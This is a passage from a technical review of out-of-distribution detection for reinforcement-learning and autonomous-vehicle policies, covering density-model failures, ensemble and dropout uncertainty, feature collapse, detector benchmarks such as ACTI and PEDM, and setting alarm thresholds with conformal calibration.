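This explanation is probably incomplete. *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity cannot explain failures where both sets of images are similarly complex, and says the fundamental reasons remain unresolved. It is also unclear how training affects the failure. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it throughout training and concluded that stopping early would not prevent it, but *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

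### Repairs that move the failure

Kim and Yoon compared several fixes on ten pairs of image sets. A complexity correction adjusts the likelihood for how simple an image is. A typicality test flags an image if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. A likelihood ratio compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model that captures general background patterns. The table gives AUROCs for three of the pairs, with the familiar set first.

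| Score | Photographs, then house numbers | Photographs, then faces | Digits, then clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Typicality (entropy version) | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| SPEM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first three repairs all help with house numbers, but each does worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose reliably among them.

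SPEM, Kim and Yoon's own method, looks much better. It compares an image's features with those of the training images, adds more noise the less similar they are, and then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. The noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar images, which lowers their likelihood. But the features come from a large network already trained on a broad collection of photographs, and the density model contributed very little in these tests. The similarity score alone did as well as SPEM or better on nine of the ten pairs, and a version that gave the density model only the noise also did about as well.

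Kim and Yoon also replaced the similarities with artificial ones that had an AUROC of only about 0.76, and SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82. They take this as evidence that the likelihood adds information. But these three tests all used house numbers as the familiar data, and likelihood alone scores above 0.99 on the same pairs, so combining it with a poor similarity score made detection considerably worse.

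*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the older fixes for relying on only one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood. Its method keeps the responses from many points inside the model, but it evaluates inputs in batches, whereas a shuttle has to check each image as it arrives.

### Too many readings

Mahalanobis distance and kernel density estimation also have problems as the number of readings grows. For d independent readings that follow bell curves, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). If one reading is off by five standard deviations, the squared distance rises by 25 on average.

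| Number of readings | Usual score | Average score with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ± 2 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 125 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 ± 78 | 3,097 |

The fault is obvious with two readings, but ordinary variation hides it when there are 3,072. An image with every pixel at its average value would score 0, the most familiar score possible, even though no training image would look like it.

Kernel density estimation can follow irregular shapes, such as the shuttle's two usual positions on either side of a path, but it needs data throughout the space. If an engineer divides each reading's range into ten parts, two readings give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. An hour of driving at ten observations a second supplies only 36,000. With eight readings, almost every new observation is therefore far from its nearest neighbours, so the engineer has to widen the bell curves, which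 blurs the shapes the method was meant to capture. Mittag and colleagues recommend selecting or compressing the readings first.

Fitting the familiar data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection either. In one test, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gradually replaced the fitted covariance of the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis scores with one that has equal variance in every direction. As the covariance changed, the model described the familiar data increasingly poorly but got better at detecting unfamiliar data.

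Density models are more dependable when the input has few features. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute this result to tabular data having fewer features and weaker correlations between them.

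Their claim that the likelihood failure is rare in such data depends partly on how they define it. They count a failure only if enough other detectors beat the flow and each of them does so by more than a set margin. On the yeast data set, the flow had an AUROC below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because one of the seven detectors that beat it did so by only 0.0002. But the average AUROC does not depend on this definition, and it supports using a flow on the shuttle's speeds and positions rather than on its raw camera images.

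### Confidence that grows with distance

ReLU units also cause trouble inside the policy. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that classifiers built from them almost always produce high-confidence predictions there. If an input moves outwards in a fixed direction and t is its distance, the network eventually becomes a linear function of t. The gap between two logits is then

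g(t) = at + b

Unless a is zero, the gap keeps growing as t increases and the probability of one option approaches 1, even though nothing about the input makes the prediction more reliable. With a = 2 and b = −1, that probability is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.95 at t = 2 and 0.9999 at t = 5.

An ensemble may not solve this. Suppose three networks estimate the shuttle's collision risk, and their outputs before the logistic function are −t, −2t and −3t. The training data ends at t = 1.

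| t | Variance before the logistic function | Mean collision probability | Variance of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

The networks' raw outputs disagree more and more, as one would expect from *Deep Insights*. But all three lines slope downwards, so the probabilities converge on zero. A planner that uses the variance of those probabilities, as Lütjens and colleagues' does, would therefore treat the manoeuvre as safe. Kahn and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by using the raw outputs. It would not help if the three slopes were equal, which could happen because the networks have the same design and learn from much the same data. Fixed random priors make equal slopes less likely but do not rule them out.

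To fix this, Hein and colleagues add training inputs far from the real data and penalise confident predictions on them and on the nearby inputs where the network is most confident. They report that this greatly reduced confidence far from the data and hardly affected ordinary predictions. They propose the method for bounded inputs such as images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on images cannot become arbitrarily high anyway, because pixel values have limits.

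*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the data. The guarantee does not cover moderately unfamiliar inputs, and the pedestrians who did not raise the uncertainty estimate in Lütjens and colleagues' work had quite ordinary positions and speeds.

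### What dropout leaves out

Ian Osband had already objected in 2016 to the flaw that the copied data set exposes, dropout's indifference to the amount of data. The simplest case is a network with one weight w and one input x. Let p be the probability of keeping the unit on. Engineers usually divide the output by p so that its average stays at wx. The output is then wx/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives

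variance = w²x²(1 − p) / p

For w = 2, x = 1 and p = 0.7, the output is either 2.86 or 0, and the variance is 1.71. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so the variance is the same whether engineers fitted w to ten examples or ten million. The variance of a standard statistical estimate shrinks as the number of examples grows. If every example has x = 1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of the estimated weight falls from 0.1 after ten examples to 0.0000001 after ten million.

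In this example, dropout's variance increases with distance. It grows with the square of x, as the correct variance does, so it would reach 171 at x = 10.

Osband and colleagues repeated the objection in 2018 for a network that adds up d equal units, where dropout keeps each unit with probability p. The standard deviation of the output divided by its mean is √((1 − p)/(dp)). At p = 0.7, this ratio is 0.33 for four units and 0.07 for a hundred, so an engineer could make the network look much more certain just by widening it.

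The repair in *Concrete Dropout* lets the uncertainty shrink as more data arrives. In the one-weight example, p would have to rise to about 0.976 to give the correct variance for ten examples, and almost to 1 for ten million. But the same p applies to every input, so it can reflect how much data there is overall, but not that the shuttle has driven one path a million times and another only twice. Any difference in uncertainty between those paths has to come from the weights and the inputs. This may help explain why concrete dropout did badly in Sedlmeier and colleagues' comparison, though their networks were very small.

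### Features that lose the difference

A network learns to discard differences between inputs that do not matter for its training task. If every pedestrian in training behaved alike, the shuttle's policy could safely represent a person on foot and a person on a scooter with the same features. Researchers call this *feature collapse*. If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), then any score that depends only on the features is the same for both.

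External detectors and uncertainty inside the network can both miss an unfamiliar situation if the features they rely on leave out what makes it different. Zhang and colleagues' external detector measures Mahalanobis distance in the policy's features, and an ensemble whose members share their early layers also depends on common features. An ensemble of separate networks is less vulnerable, but its members can still learn to ignore the same differences if they train on the same task.

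Kim and colleagues may have found an example when they tested seven deep detectors on *embeddings*, which are features extracted by another network. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.95 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs but only 0.53 to 0.58 on embeddings of house numbers. The detectors work in different ways, so the most likely explanation is that the house-number embeddings had lost most of what distinguished normal images from anomalous ones.

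One repair is to constrain training so that distances between inputs survive in the features:

A‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ B‖x − x′‖

where A and B are positive constants. The left inequality prevents two different inputs from having identical features. It also forces the network to preserve differences that do not matter, such as the shapes of clouds, so some of the disadvantages of raw pixels return.

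Another option is to take features from a network trained on much more varied data. This worked very well in Kim and Yoon's tests, where similarity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all ten pairs. But most of those pairs differ as obviously as animals and house numbers do, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would detect a pedestrian on a scooter.

### What a combination could catch

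Richter and Roy were right to doubt ensembles and dropout on very unfamiliar inputs, but an autoencoder alone is not a safe replacement. Both an autoencoder and a collision network can extrapolate linearly far beyond the training data, so a speed reading of ten times the usual maximum could produce both a low reconstruction error and a confident prediction. Adding more networks of either kind may not help. A simple limit on each reading would catch such a reading, as would Mahalanobis distance.

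Collapsed features are the other shared weakness. Combining critic disagreement with a novelty score helps little if both rely on the same features and those features do not distinguish the scooter from familiar objects. An autoencoder applied to the raw image could still detect the scooter, because anything the encoder discards tends to increase the reconstruction error, but it could just as easily flag a new shop sign.

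Other faults affect only one kind of signal, and a second signal can cover them. A kernel density estimate on a few well-chosen readings, for example, depends directly on how many training examples lie nearby, which dropout does not measure. Fog might pass both a likelihood test and an autoencoder check, since Chen and colleagues found that autoencoders can rebuild plain images especially well. A typicality test should catch it, because the log-likelihood in the fog example would be almost 39 standard deviations above its usual value.

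Combining monitors helps less when they fail in the same situations. Two monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous situations will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. All of these checks could miss a pedestrian who is at an ordinary distance and speed but is about to refuse to give way, because nothing in the current observation is unfamiliar yet.

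## What comparative tests of detectors show

Before 2021, researchers who tested a detector for reinforcement learning usually built their own altered environments, which made it hard to compare results between papers. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common set of tests based on three standard tasks:

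- In CartPole, they made gravity, the force on the cart, the length of the pole or one of the masses up to ten times larger or smaller.
- In Pendulum, where a motor swings a pole upright, they changed gravity, mass, length, top speed or torque by a factor of up to twenty.
- In Pong, a video game, they added noise or blur to the images or reduced them to coarse blocks.

They then kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed, so the test would have left out harmless changes, like the red brick under the campus shuttle.

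Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared three ways to measure uncertainty in the agent's own networks: Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of whole units), and ensembles. They concluded that ensembles worked best overall, but their main tables give only the best of several trials. The averages, in an appendix, are less impressive.

| CartPole version | Method | Best AUROC | Mean of five trials |
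|---|---|---|---|
| Pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| Pole four times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| Gravity eight times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Force a quarter as strong | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |

With the longer pole, the ensemble and DropConnect were almost equal on average, although the ensemble varied less between trials. On Pendulum, dropout had the highest scores, with a best mean of 0.68, but the ensemble's results come from different versions of the task. On Pong, the ensemble was much better at detecting blur, and DropConnect was slightly better at detecting weak noise.

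Later benchmarks need to account for variation between trials. Under strong gravity, DropConnect's AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.992 over five trials, so a researcher who trained only one network could have judged the method either mediocre or nearly perfect.

### Eight detectors and one lunar lander

The methods in that comparison were all internal, whereas OOD-RL-Bench tests external detectors. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight of them to 30 ordinary flights by one LunarLander policy that had learned to land reliably. The state consists of eight numbers, such as the lander's position, speed and tilt. The researchers then tested each detector on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of disturbance. A flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the disturbance began at step 166.

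| Disturbance | Effect | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Values of some readings change places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | All readings jump to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 |
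| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | The lander often repeats an old engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Changes of state grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

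The time-series detector, a simpler relative of DEXTER, summarises a window of recent readings. It succeeded with three of the sensor faults, and PEDM succeeded with three of the four faults in the lander's movement, which is consistent with the arguments for each approach. The delayed readings were hard to detect because each was normal on its own.

Averaged over all nine disturbances, the detectors ranked as follows. A delay of 334 steps means that the flight ended without an alarm.

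| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

The *Lyapunov* detector finds the stretch of a familiar flight that most resembles the current one, then measures how fast the two diverge. *CUSUM* is the cumulative sum that DEXTER's designers also used, here used as a detector by itself. It subtracts a small slack at each step to keep ordinary fluctuations from building up. Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to detect gradual drift best, but it didn't, and its overall average was no better than chance.

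Even PEDM, the leading detector, would be difficult to use, because to catch 95% of the disturbed steps it would on average have to flag 38% of the undisturbed ones.

How hard a disturbance appears to detect depends partly on its strength. PEDM's AUROC was only 0.608 when dynamics scaling made every change of state 1.15 times its normal size, whereas the 0.927 in the table comes from a factor of 2.2. Weaker sensor noise might also have been difficult to detect, so the table is not proof that sensor faults are easier to detect in general.

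The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may also be partly due to the labels. Mittag and colleagues count every step after the onset as anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. Suppose the engine fired on 27% of these steps, and a detector scored every affected step above all clean ones but scored the rest no differently from clean steps. Its AUROC would be 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64, which is what PEDM achieved. But PEDM also raised no alarm in these flights, so it probably missed many of the affected steps.

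### Scores that drift during an episode

A detector's scores can change during an episode even when nothing is wrong, which is called *score drift*. A simpler test that compared each detector's scores before and after the onset in the same episode could therefore give misleading results. Suppose the shuttle begins each trip on an empty path and ends it in a busy square, where the next state is harder to predict. A detector might give scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the path and 4, 5 and 6 in the square. If a fault began halfway and had no effect, every later score would still be higher than every earlier one, and the AUROC would be a perfect 1.

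A *matched-time comparison* pairs each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one run from the same random seed. It compares only scores from the same time steps after the onset of the disturbance. In the example, both sets of scores would be 4, 5 and 6, so the AUROC would be 0.5, correctly indicating that the detector did not detect the disturbance.

The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 in the simpler test to 0.539 with matched times, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Mittag and colleagues also took flights with no disturbance and labelled the steps from 166 onwards as anomalous. The Lyapunov detector still separated these steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

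Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. Kernel density estimation scored 0.376 in the same check because it rated the later part of an ordinary flight as more familiar than the earlier part. This would have lowered its score on the simpler test.

Matching the times does not remove all the effects of drift, because the AUROC still pools every step after the onset. If a fault raised each score in the example by 0.5, the disturbed scores would be 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Each is higher than the twin's score at the same step, but the AUROC is only 0.67, because 4.5 is lower than the twin's later scores of 5 and 6, and 5.5 is lower than 6. A detector that corrected its own scores for drift would have a higher AUROC.

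The twin is also a less exact match when the disturbance acts during the flight. The two landers start in the same way but follow different paths after the onset, so the comparison includes all of the fault's later effects. Kernel density estimation came first for the stuck actuator because repeating an old engine command soon carried the lander into unusual states, and the detector responded to those. It could detect that something had gone wrong, but could not identify the actuator as the cause.

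### ACTI and the idea of running time backwards

In a later study, Mittag and colleagues tried to distinguish faults from transitions that are always hard to predict. Their detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), is inspired by the physics of time reversal. It uses two networks trained on clean episodes. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model predicts the current state from the next state and action. If loose gravel makes a transition hard to predict in both directions, subtracting one model's result from the other's should cancel the difficulty.

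The score takes three steps:

1. Compute the contrast between the two models, i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a), where q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and reverse models give to what actually happened.
2. Compare it with its usual value at that point in an episode, z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t), where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at step t of clean episodes.
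3. Average z over the last 20 steps.

Step 2 corrects for drift. If the contrast at step 300 is usually 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3 and −1 both give a z of 4. The absolute value matters because a fault can raise or lower the contrast. In one test on Breakout, a video game, the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value and close to 0.5 when ACTI counted changes in only one direction.

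Mittag and colleagues also corrected two weaknesses of their first benchmark. They used six environments with ten separately trained policies in each, so that the result would not depend on one lucky policy. Before running any detector, they measured how much each disturbance altered the episodes and used this to set five levels of strength, from weak to strong. They left out any combination of disturbance and environment in which they could not control the disturbance's effect.

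The table gives matched-time AUROCs for ACTI and nine of the other detectors.

| Detector | Mean of six environments | LunarLander | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.988 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.885 | 0.981 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.974 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.829 | 0.909 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
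| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0.959 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 0.637 | 0.877 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.816 | 0.666 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.657 |

ACTI's lead was largest for weak disturbances. At the lowest level, ACTI reached 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. It also scored transitions about 127 times faster than PEDM.

Kernel density estimation beat Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander, which has eight readings, but did far worse on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 45. This is expected, because kernel density estimation needs data throughout the space of possible readings, and that space grows with the number of readings. The ranking of detectors in one environment is therefore a poor guide to their ranking in another.

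The average of 0.958 covers only sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator, the four disturbances that met the requirements in all six environments. The first three were among the easiest to detect on LunarLander. Observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest, each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. Where Mittag and colleagues could test them, the results were mixed. For observation delay, ACTI scored about 0.68 in both LunarLander and Breakout, and PEDM scored higher on LunarLander, at 0.73. For action-conditioned dynamics, ACTI reached 0.89 in Breakout but only 0.63 in Acrobot.

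### Why the forward model was enough

To test whether the reverse model helped, Mittag and colleagues built ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model but keeps the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised alarms about two steps sooner, and its area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged steps are real anomalies, was slightly but significantly higher. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, although they had set out to test ACTI.

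They suggest two reasons why the reverse model added nothing. The calibration may already remove the difficulty that the two directions share, and the two models may make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate each time step separately | +0.009 | −16.4 |
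| Include the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Add the reverse model | −0.002 | +2.2 |

The first two effects come from disturbances of middle strength, and the others from all five levels. Averaging made the biggest difference to accuracy because it reduces random variation in the scores. Suppose a fault raises every score by half a standard deviation. A single disturbed score is then higher than a single clean one only 64% of the time, but if the scores are independent, an average of 20 disturbed scores is higher than an average of 20 clean ones 94% of the time.

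ACTI beat PEDM by 0.041, about as much as averaging contributed, but PEDM scored each step on its own. PEDM might have closed most of the gap with the same averaging and calibration. An engineer who already runs PEDM on a vehicle could try adding both before replacing it, although ACTI-Forward would still need much less computing.

Calibrating each step separately would also be hard outside a simulator, because it assumes that step 300 of one episode resembles step 300 of another. A shuttle that runs all day has no such episodes, so its engineers would need to calibrate by something else, such as its position on the route.

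Including the action made surprisingly little difference. In Breakout, a version of ACTI that ignored actions scored 0.897, against 0.894 for the full version, even though action-conditioned dynamics should be where the action helps most. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information beyond the state.

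In an early trial with one policy and no matched times, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, nine times as much as in the main study. A check on clean episodes suggests how such inflated results can arise. Mittag and colleagues again labelled the later part of each clean episode as anomalous, and eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated it significantly from the earlier part. Nearly every detector flagged about 5% of clean steps, as intended, so these eight had not raised an unusual number of alarms. Their scores had drifted, and a test within each episode would have counted the drift as successful detection. ACTI's calibration evidently did not remove all of the drift.

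PEDM's detection speed also differed greatly between the two studies. In the first, on LunarLander, it took at least 115 steps on average to detect each type of disturbance. In the later study it averaged 12.5 steps, close to ACTI's 11.1. The studies used different environments and disturbance strengths, but they also set PEDM's alarm threshold differently. The first used the highest score in a set of clean episodes, while the second used the 95th percentile. Most of the delay in the first study therefore probably came from the threshold rather than from PEDM's predictions.

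### Both families on the same policies

Neither benchmark by Mittag and colleagues tests uncertainty inside the policy. Their ensemble disagreement method uses separate networks that predict the next state. Its modest scores are not evidence against an ensemble of critics like the one Danesh and colleagues use, because the critics may disagree in different situations than those networks do.

Prashant and colleagues argue for transition models by comparing four cases, in which the variance of the value estimates and the probability of the transition are each either high or low. The transition probability correctly indicates whether the situation is OOD in all four cases, and the variance does so in only two. This result was almost guaranteed, because they define OOD by the probability of the transition. They count it as a false alarm when a critic's estimates vary widely in a state with ordinary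 transitions, but the shuttle's engineers might still want to know that the policy has no reliable estimate of what will follow.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) compared the two families of detectors on the same policies in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. The policies played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Each policy trained on only four levels, and the detectors then had to distinguish images of those levels from images of new ones. The comparison used the eight of 40 training runs that reached the highest possible score.

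The internal signal was the policy's entropy, which should be low in situations the policy has learned to handle. The external detectors were an autoencoder and two methods, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, that train one network to generate outliers and another to distinguish them from real observations.

| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
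| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the finished policy | 0.63 |

The result at the top of the table comes from the entropy of an early copy of the policy, which had barely begun to learn and would not be used to play the game. Sedlmeier and colleagues present it as a success for policy entropy, but by the definitions used here the early copy is an external detector, because it is separate from the policy that chooses the actions. The finished policy's entropy, which is an internal signal, had the lowest median, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.76.

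The early copy's success also fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as expected, but detection was worse at the end than at the beginning. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later keeps only those that help it play. This would be feature collapse, which also affects other detectors.

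The experiment is weak evidence against internal uncertainty signals in general. Entropy is one of the simplest of these signals and a poor guide to how much training data there was. The test also counts every image from a new level as unfamiliar, even if it closely resembles a training image or the policy confidently chooses the right action.

The two lines of research have often used different kinds of agent, which makes their results harder to compare. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) observes that researchers had tried most internal methods almost exclusively on Q-learning. Sedlmeier and colleagues' CoinRun policies used proximal policy optimization, which trains a separate policy network. OOD-RL-Bench would suit a direct comparison because its LunarLander agent uses Q-learning and it accepts any detector that turns a recorded episode into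 a list of scores. A researcher could train ten Q-networks with random priors and test their disagreement as a detector against PEDM.

### Faults that never reached the policy

A high AUROC in these benchmarks does not show that a detector would prevent accidents. In the tests of sensor noise, sensor dropout, correlation breaks, regime switches and observation delay, Mittag and colleagues altered the recording after the flight. The policy had flown with correct readings, so the fault could not have made it crash. Three of the four disturbances included in ACTI's average of 0.958 were simulated this way.

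On a real shuttle, the policy would act on the faulty readings. If the measured position were wrong by half a metre, the policy would steer to correct an error that did not exist and soon put the shuttle in the wrong place. The shuttle's unusual movements might make the fault easier to detect, but there would also be less time to respond.

The stuck actuator and the changes to the dynamics did affect the policy during the flight, but the detectors scored the episodes afterwards, so no alarm could slow the lander or hand over control. A detector that flagged a stuck engine only one step before a crash would still improve its AUROC. An early alarm may not help either. Lütjens and colleagues found that dropped observations raised their vehicle's uncertainty and made it more cautious, but the extra caution did not reduce collisions. YRC-Bench measures what happens after a handover, but it tests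 agents on unfamiliar tasks rather than with broken sensors or engines.

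## Setting the alarm threshold

With Richter and Roy's 99th-percentile threshold, about 1% of familiar images should raise a false alarm. A vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so it would raise about 720 false alarms an hour. Many of these would come in bursts, because consecutive scores tend to be similar. But even if passengers noticed only 50 separate interruptions an hour, that would be almost one a minute.

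A detector that ranks cases well can still have this problem. Suppose that its AUROC is 0.95, well above the 0.874 that PEDM averaged in the first benchmark by Mittag and colleagues. If the familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of the same width, their averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the choice of threshold has these results:

| False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar steps caught |
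|---|---|
| 7,200 | 85% |
| 720 | 50% |
| 72 | 22% |
| 1 | 3% |

AUROC takes every threshold into account, including those nobody would use. An engineer who can accept at most one false alarm an hour cares only about how well the detector performs at thresholds that meet that limit.

A fault usually lasts for many steps, so the detector gets many chances to catch it. If each step has an independent 3% chance of raising the alarm, the alarm takes about 32 steps on average, or 1.6 seconds. A shuttle travelling at five metres per second covers eight metres in that time. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) therefore aims to minimize the worst-case expected delay for a given limit on false alarms.

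### What smoothing buys and costs

Averaging the scores over time, as ACTI does, can improve this trade-off. Suppose ordinary scores vary independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer allows one wrongly flagged decision an hour. The threshold is then 4.19 for single scores but 0.94 for the average of the last 20.

| A fault raises every score by | Delay with single scores | Delay with a 20-step average |
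|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,400 steps | About 20 steps |
| 2 | About 70 steps | About 10 steps |
| 5 | 1 or 2 steps | About 4 steps |

For the smallest fault, averaging cuts the delay from 70 seconds to one second. For the largest fault, it adds a few steps because the average still contains scores from before the fault. A large fault that lasted only two steps would raise the average by 0.5, which is usually too little to trigger an alarm, although single scores would almost always catch it. Averaging also helps less in practice because real scores are not independent, so less of their variation cancels out.

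A detector can also wait for evidence by predicting further ahead. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested RIQN with predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. A detector has to wait at least 20 steps to check a 20-step prediction. The longer predictions helped with slowly drifting sensors, as Danesh and Fern had expected, but the average AUROC over all disturbances was similar for the three settings.

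The best threshold can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. If the shuttle's scores are normally higher in a busy square than on an empty path, a threshold that suits the square will be too high for the path. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a cumulative-sum detector with a separate threshold for each driving mode, which shortened detection delays at the same or lower false-alarm rates. More detailed information about the usual errors also helps. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the best cumulative-sum detector had a delay of 3 samples, compared with 8 for the one given the least information about how the errors were distributed, at comparable false-alarm rates.

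### Conformal calibration

The thresholds in these examples come from bell curves, which real scores may not follow. *Conformal calibration* sets a threshold from recorded scores without assuming any particular distribution. For 99 scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 scores from normal situations that the detector did not train on.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
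3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 95.
4. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds it.

With M normal scores and a target false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, with 99 scores and a target rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold.

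A stricter false-alarm target needs more calibration scores. With only 18 scores and a target of 5%, the threshold would have to be the 19th-ranked score, which does not exist. A target of one false alarm in 72,000 decisions requires at least 71,999 scores.

The method keeps false alarms within the 5% limit for any score, even if the detector outputs random numbers. Such a detector would catch only 5% of dangers. The limit also applies only to the average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 independent scores, the false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a single set could easily give a rate of 8%.

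### From single steps to whole trips

The reasoning about places assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Successive steps of one trip violate this assumption because each score is usually close to the one before it. Scores from 99 steps on an empty path are therefore a poor guide to the score at the first step in a busy square.

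Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that a weaker guarantee still holds. If every calibration score comes from a different trip, a randomly chosen step of a new trip can be exchangeable with them, even though the steps within that trip are related. But the 5% then applies to each step, not to the whole trip. With trips of 1,000 steps, all the false alarms might fall in one trip out of 20, or nearly every trip might contain some.

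Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that learned household tasks from demonstrations. The policy repeatedly plans several actions ahead, and a detector called STAC measures how much successive plans differ for the same future moments. STAC adds up these differences from the start of the episode. The total never falls, so it exceeds the threshold at some point in an episode only if the final total does. Agia and colleagues therefore calibrated the threshold on the final totals of successful episodes. With a target of 5%, a new successful episode has at most a 5% chance of containing any false alarm.

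If the score can fall again during an episode, an engineer can set the threshold using each episode's highest score. The shuttle's engineers would record 99 normal trips, sort the 99 highest scores and take the 95th smallest. A false alarm would then interrupt about one normal trip in 20 on average, or one every 200 minutes if trips last ten minutes. But each trip supplies only one calibration score instead of thousands. The threshold will also be higher than one that allows false alarms on 5% of single steps, so the detector will miss more dangers or react to them later.

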